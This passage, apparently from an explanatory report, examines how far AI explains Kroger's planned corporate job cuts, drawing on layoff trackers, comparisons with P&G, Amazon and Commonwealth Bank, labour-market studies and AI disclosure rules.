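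Neither Challenger nor Goldman can have counted all of Kroger's planned cuts as AI layoffs when Foran announced them. Kroger announced 3,000 cuts, while Challenger's AI total for all of October was 1,265 and Goldman's was about 1,200. Challenger's categories don't appear to overlap, so a cut with two stated reasons probably goes under only one, and the first reason Foran gave was simplification. The main counts of AI layoffs therefore seem to have left out cuts that most newspaper readers saw described as AI layoffs.

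The November count of job cuts in Ohio probably includes Procter & Gamble's worldwide plan. P&G, the Cincinnati maker of Tide and Pampers, said that month that it would cut 20–30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030. About 52,000 people in 35 countries work in the affected areas, according to trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026), so the plan would cut roughly 10,400 to 15,600 jobs. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 cuts for consumer products companies in November and 15,790 for Ohio, up from 1,380 in the state a year earlier.

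Challenger's monthly AI figures depend heavily on a few big announcements. May and November together account for 42% of this year's AI-attributed cuts. If Challenger attributed all of P&G's planned cuts to AI, they make up between half and three-quarters of November's AI total, though many of those jobs are outside the United States and some will still exist in 2029.

An employer's stated reason can mislead in both directions. Take an invented company that removes 100 office roles:

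- 40 were duplicates after a merger of two departments
- 30 moved to a cheaper country
- 30 went because AI took over the tasks, and 20 of those were already vacant

When a hypothetical company lays off 80 people, a count of AI layoffs rises by 80 if the company names AI as its reason and doesn't rise if it names restructuring. In this example, AI actually accounts for 30 lost roles, of which only 10 were layoffs.

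Companies have a motive to overstate AI's role in job cuts, because investors tend to like AI more than slow sales. They also have a motive to understate it, because employees and customers may dislike AI. Lichtenberg points out that Goldman's count leaves out jobs that disappear through attrition or a hiring freeze. Kroger can cut many of its 3,000 jobs in those ways.

Some companies cut staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that the money for such jobs is going to AI whether or not AI replaces the jobs themselves, Lichtenberg reports. AI explains such a cut by the definition at the start of this section, even though no software has taken over the work. This seems unlikely to be the main reason for Kroger's cuts, because its spending on AI is probably small next to its spending on stores.

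AI-attributed job cuts rose 160% in the first 11 months of 2026, while announced cuts of all kinds fell 41%. Over half of that fall came from government, where cuts dropped 92%, from around 300,000 a year earlier to 23,794, which weakens the evidence that employers are relabelling ordinary cuts as AI cuts. Outside government, announced cuts still fell by roughly a quarter. The totals are consistent with relabelling, but also with AI cuts growing while other kinds became rarer.

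### Three other employers

Large office cuts elsewhere help to show what is unusual about Kroger's.

| Employer | Size of the cut | Main reason given | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P&G, June 2025 | Up to 7,000 jobs outside manufacturing over two years, about 15% | Smaller teams and broader roles, helped by automation | A second plan in November 2026, for factories and logistics |
| Amazon, October 2025 and January 2026 | About 30,000 corporate jobs in two rounds, nearly 9% | Fewer layers and less bureaucracy | The chief executive denied that AI was driving the first round |
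| Commonwealth Bank of Australia, July 2025 | 45 customer service jobs | An AI voice bot that answered calls | The bank withdrew the cuts in August 2025 |

P&G is the closest match to Kroger, since it is in the same city and recruits some of the same office workers. Its finance chief, Andre Schulten, presented the 2025 cuts mainly as a redesign of teams, supported by digital tools. By November 2026, the company gave automation much more prominence. Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026) reports that P&G expects $1.8 billion a year in productivity savings by the end of the decade, partly from the smaller workforce. The new plan covers physical work such as making and moving goods, which companies have been automating for much longer than office work.

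P&G's sales have held up since its office cuts began, growing 4% in the quarter to September 2026, excluding acquisitions and currency effects, according to trend.at. That is mild evidence that a large company can lose many office jobs without obvious damage, whatever the reason for the cuts. Any harm could take longer to appear, because people keep buying detergent for a while even if the marketing department is doing badly.

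Amazon's explanations for its job cuts changed within a few months. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that he expected generative AI to shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. When the company cut 14,000 jobs that October, its head of human resources wrote about AI's importance and about removing layers. Two days later Jassy told analysts that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and attributed them to culture. Accurate quotations from Amazon's executives could support any of these explanations. Foran's memo mentions both layers and technology's reshaping effects, so it can be read in nearly as many ways.

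Kroger plans to cut about four times as large a share of its office jobs as Amazon has cut, even though Amazon builds AI and employs many programmers, whose work AI has changed more than most. If technology alone determined how many office jobs a company could cut, Amazon should have been able to cut the larger share. The comparison is rough, because Kroger has given itself three years and Amazon may cut more, but it suggests that much of the difference comes from things particular to Kroger, such as its late start on offshore work.

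The Australian case is tiny, but it is the clearest because the dispute was about whether the AI had reduced the work. Commonwealth Bank said its voice bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. After the union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the bank admitted that it had not properly considered whether it still needed the jobs, apologised and let the staff stay.

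The union could win the argument because anyone in the call centre could see how many callers were waiting. Few tasks in Kroger's head office have results that are as easy to measure. If an AI agent drafts weaker supplier contracts, Kroger might not notice for a year, and by then the people who used to write them may have found other jobs.

### Studies of AI and employment

Researchers look at who has a job instead of relying on the reasons employers give for job cuts. Their results conflict, but less than the headlines suggest.

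The best-known evidence of job losses is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used monthly payroll records from ADP covering millions of US workers, and ranked occupations by how much of the work generative AI could do. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations.

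Interest rates were also rising in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, so both could have contributed to the gap. The three economists partly accounted for this by comparing workers within the same company, so that a bad year for the whole company would not distort the result. The gap also remained when they left out technology firms. It has apparently grown since. Faisal cites an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which estimated that employment for this age group in highly exposed occupations was about 19% below where it would otherwise have been.

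Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had an average effect close to zero on earnings and hours in Denmark, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 1%. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, software development and marketing. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not. Users said the chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time.

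The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when most people used AI by typing questions into a chatbot. Agents that carry out whole tasks came later, so the Danish result is more useful for understanding the past than for predicting Kroger's next three years.

A third study may reconcile the two. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard University tracked 285,000 US companies using workers' online profiles and job advertisements. Companies that adopted generative AI went on to employ fewer junior staff than other companies, mainly because they hired fewer, not because they laid more off. If that is the usual pattern, AI first reduces job seekers' chances of being hired, and most of that effect won't show up in layoff counts or surveys of existing staff.

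It would also mean that AI's effect at Kroger would show up mainly in attrition. When an analyst resigns and the team can manage with an AI tool, Kroger can leave the job unfilled without announcing a cut.

The studies also allow a rough estimate of how many jobs AI could replace. If AI saved all 8,200 corporate employees 3% of their time, as in Denmark, and Kroger could turn every saved hour into a role cut, it would need about 250 fewer people, or 8% of the planned 3,000. If newer tools saved 15%, it would need about 1,230 fewer, or 41% of the plan. AI would have to save 37% of employees' time to account for all 3,000 cuts.

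The Stanford result also implies a small number. If a tenth of Kroger's corporate staff are aged 22 to 25 and all of them work in highly exposed jobs, a 19% fall would remove about 160 of them. Both calculations show that Kroger's target is well beyond anything these researchers have measured across a whole workforce. Neither is a forecast, because a company that reorganises its offices around AI agents could save far more than one whose staff use a chatbot occasionally.

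Goldman's research suggests that the effect was spreading in 2026. In August its economists described it as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by late October Goldman said in a memo that the effect had become visible in finance, telecommunications and administrative services. Kroger's offices also do finance and administrative work.

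As of June, Goldman estimated that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month. Challenger's count of AI-attributed cuts averaged about 12,000 a month from January to October. The two figures are close mostly by coincidence, because Goldman estimates jobs missing for any reason connected with AI, including weaker hiring, while Challenger counts announced cuts.

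Wilkins doubts that AI explains the layoffs, because evidence of productivity gains is scarce. He cites a report by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak, which found that employees who use AI work 90 minutes more a day than those who don't. This is weak evidence against AI, since the busiest employees may be the most likely to try it. But it does raise the possibility that AI might lead Kroger's remaining staff to produce more reports without reducing the number of people needed.

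Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that for those who lose their jobs, finding another takes about five weeks longer, and that workers aged 35 and over are taking the biggest hit. Older workers may have more trouble finding work after leaving a head office like Kroger's, while young people may have more trouble getting hired at one.

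### What employers must disclose

US federal law does not require employers to disclose AI's part in layoffs. A notice under the WARN Act must state when and where the jobs will end and whether the cuts are permanent, but the employer doesn't have to explain why it is making them.

In March 2025, New York became the first state to require employers filing a layoff notice to state whether "technological innovation or automation" is a reason and, if so, which technology. Bloomberg reported that as of early 2026 no employer had ticked the box, although Amazon was among those that had filed notices.

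That could mean that AI was causing hardly any layoffs in New York, that employers read the question narrowly, or that their lawyers saw no benefit in answering yes. Employers can please investors at little risk by blaming AI in an interview, but a statement on an official form might come up in a lawsuit. The contrast with Challenger's tens of thousands of AI-attributed cuts suggests that many employers are more willing to name AI when the claim is vague. Kroger is based in Ohio, so it would have to answer New York's question only for layoffs at offices in New York.

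In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report quarterly to the Department of Labor on layoffs, hiring, retraining and unfilled vacancies due to AI. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current two-year Congress ends in early January 2027.

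The question about vacancies is the most useful part of the bill because it would cover jobs lost without layoffs, which layoff counts miss. Kroger would still have to decide for itself which losses to attribute to AI. If it merged three pricing teams of ten people each, gave them an AI tool and kept 18 people, it could defensibly report either 12 AI-related job losses or none.
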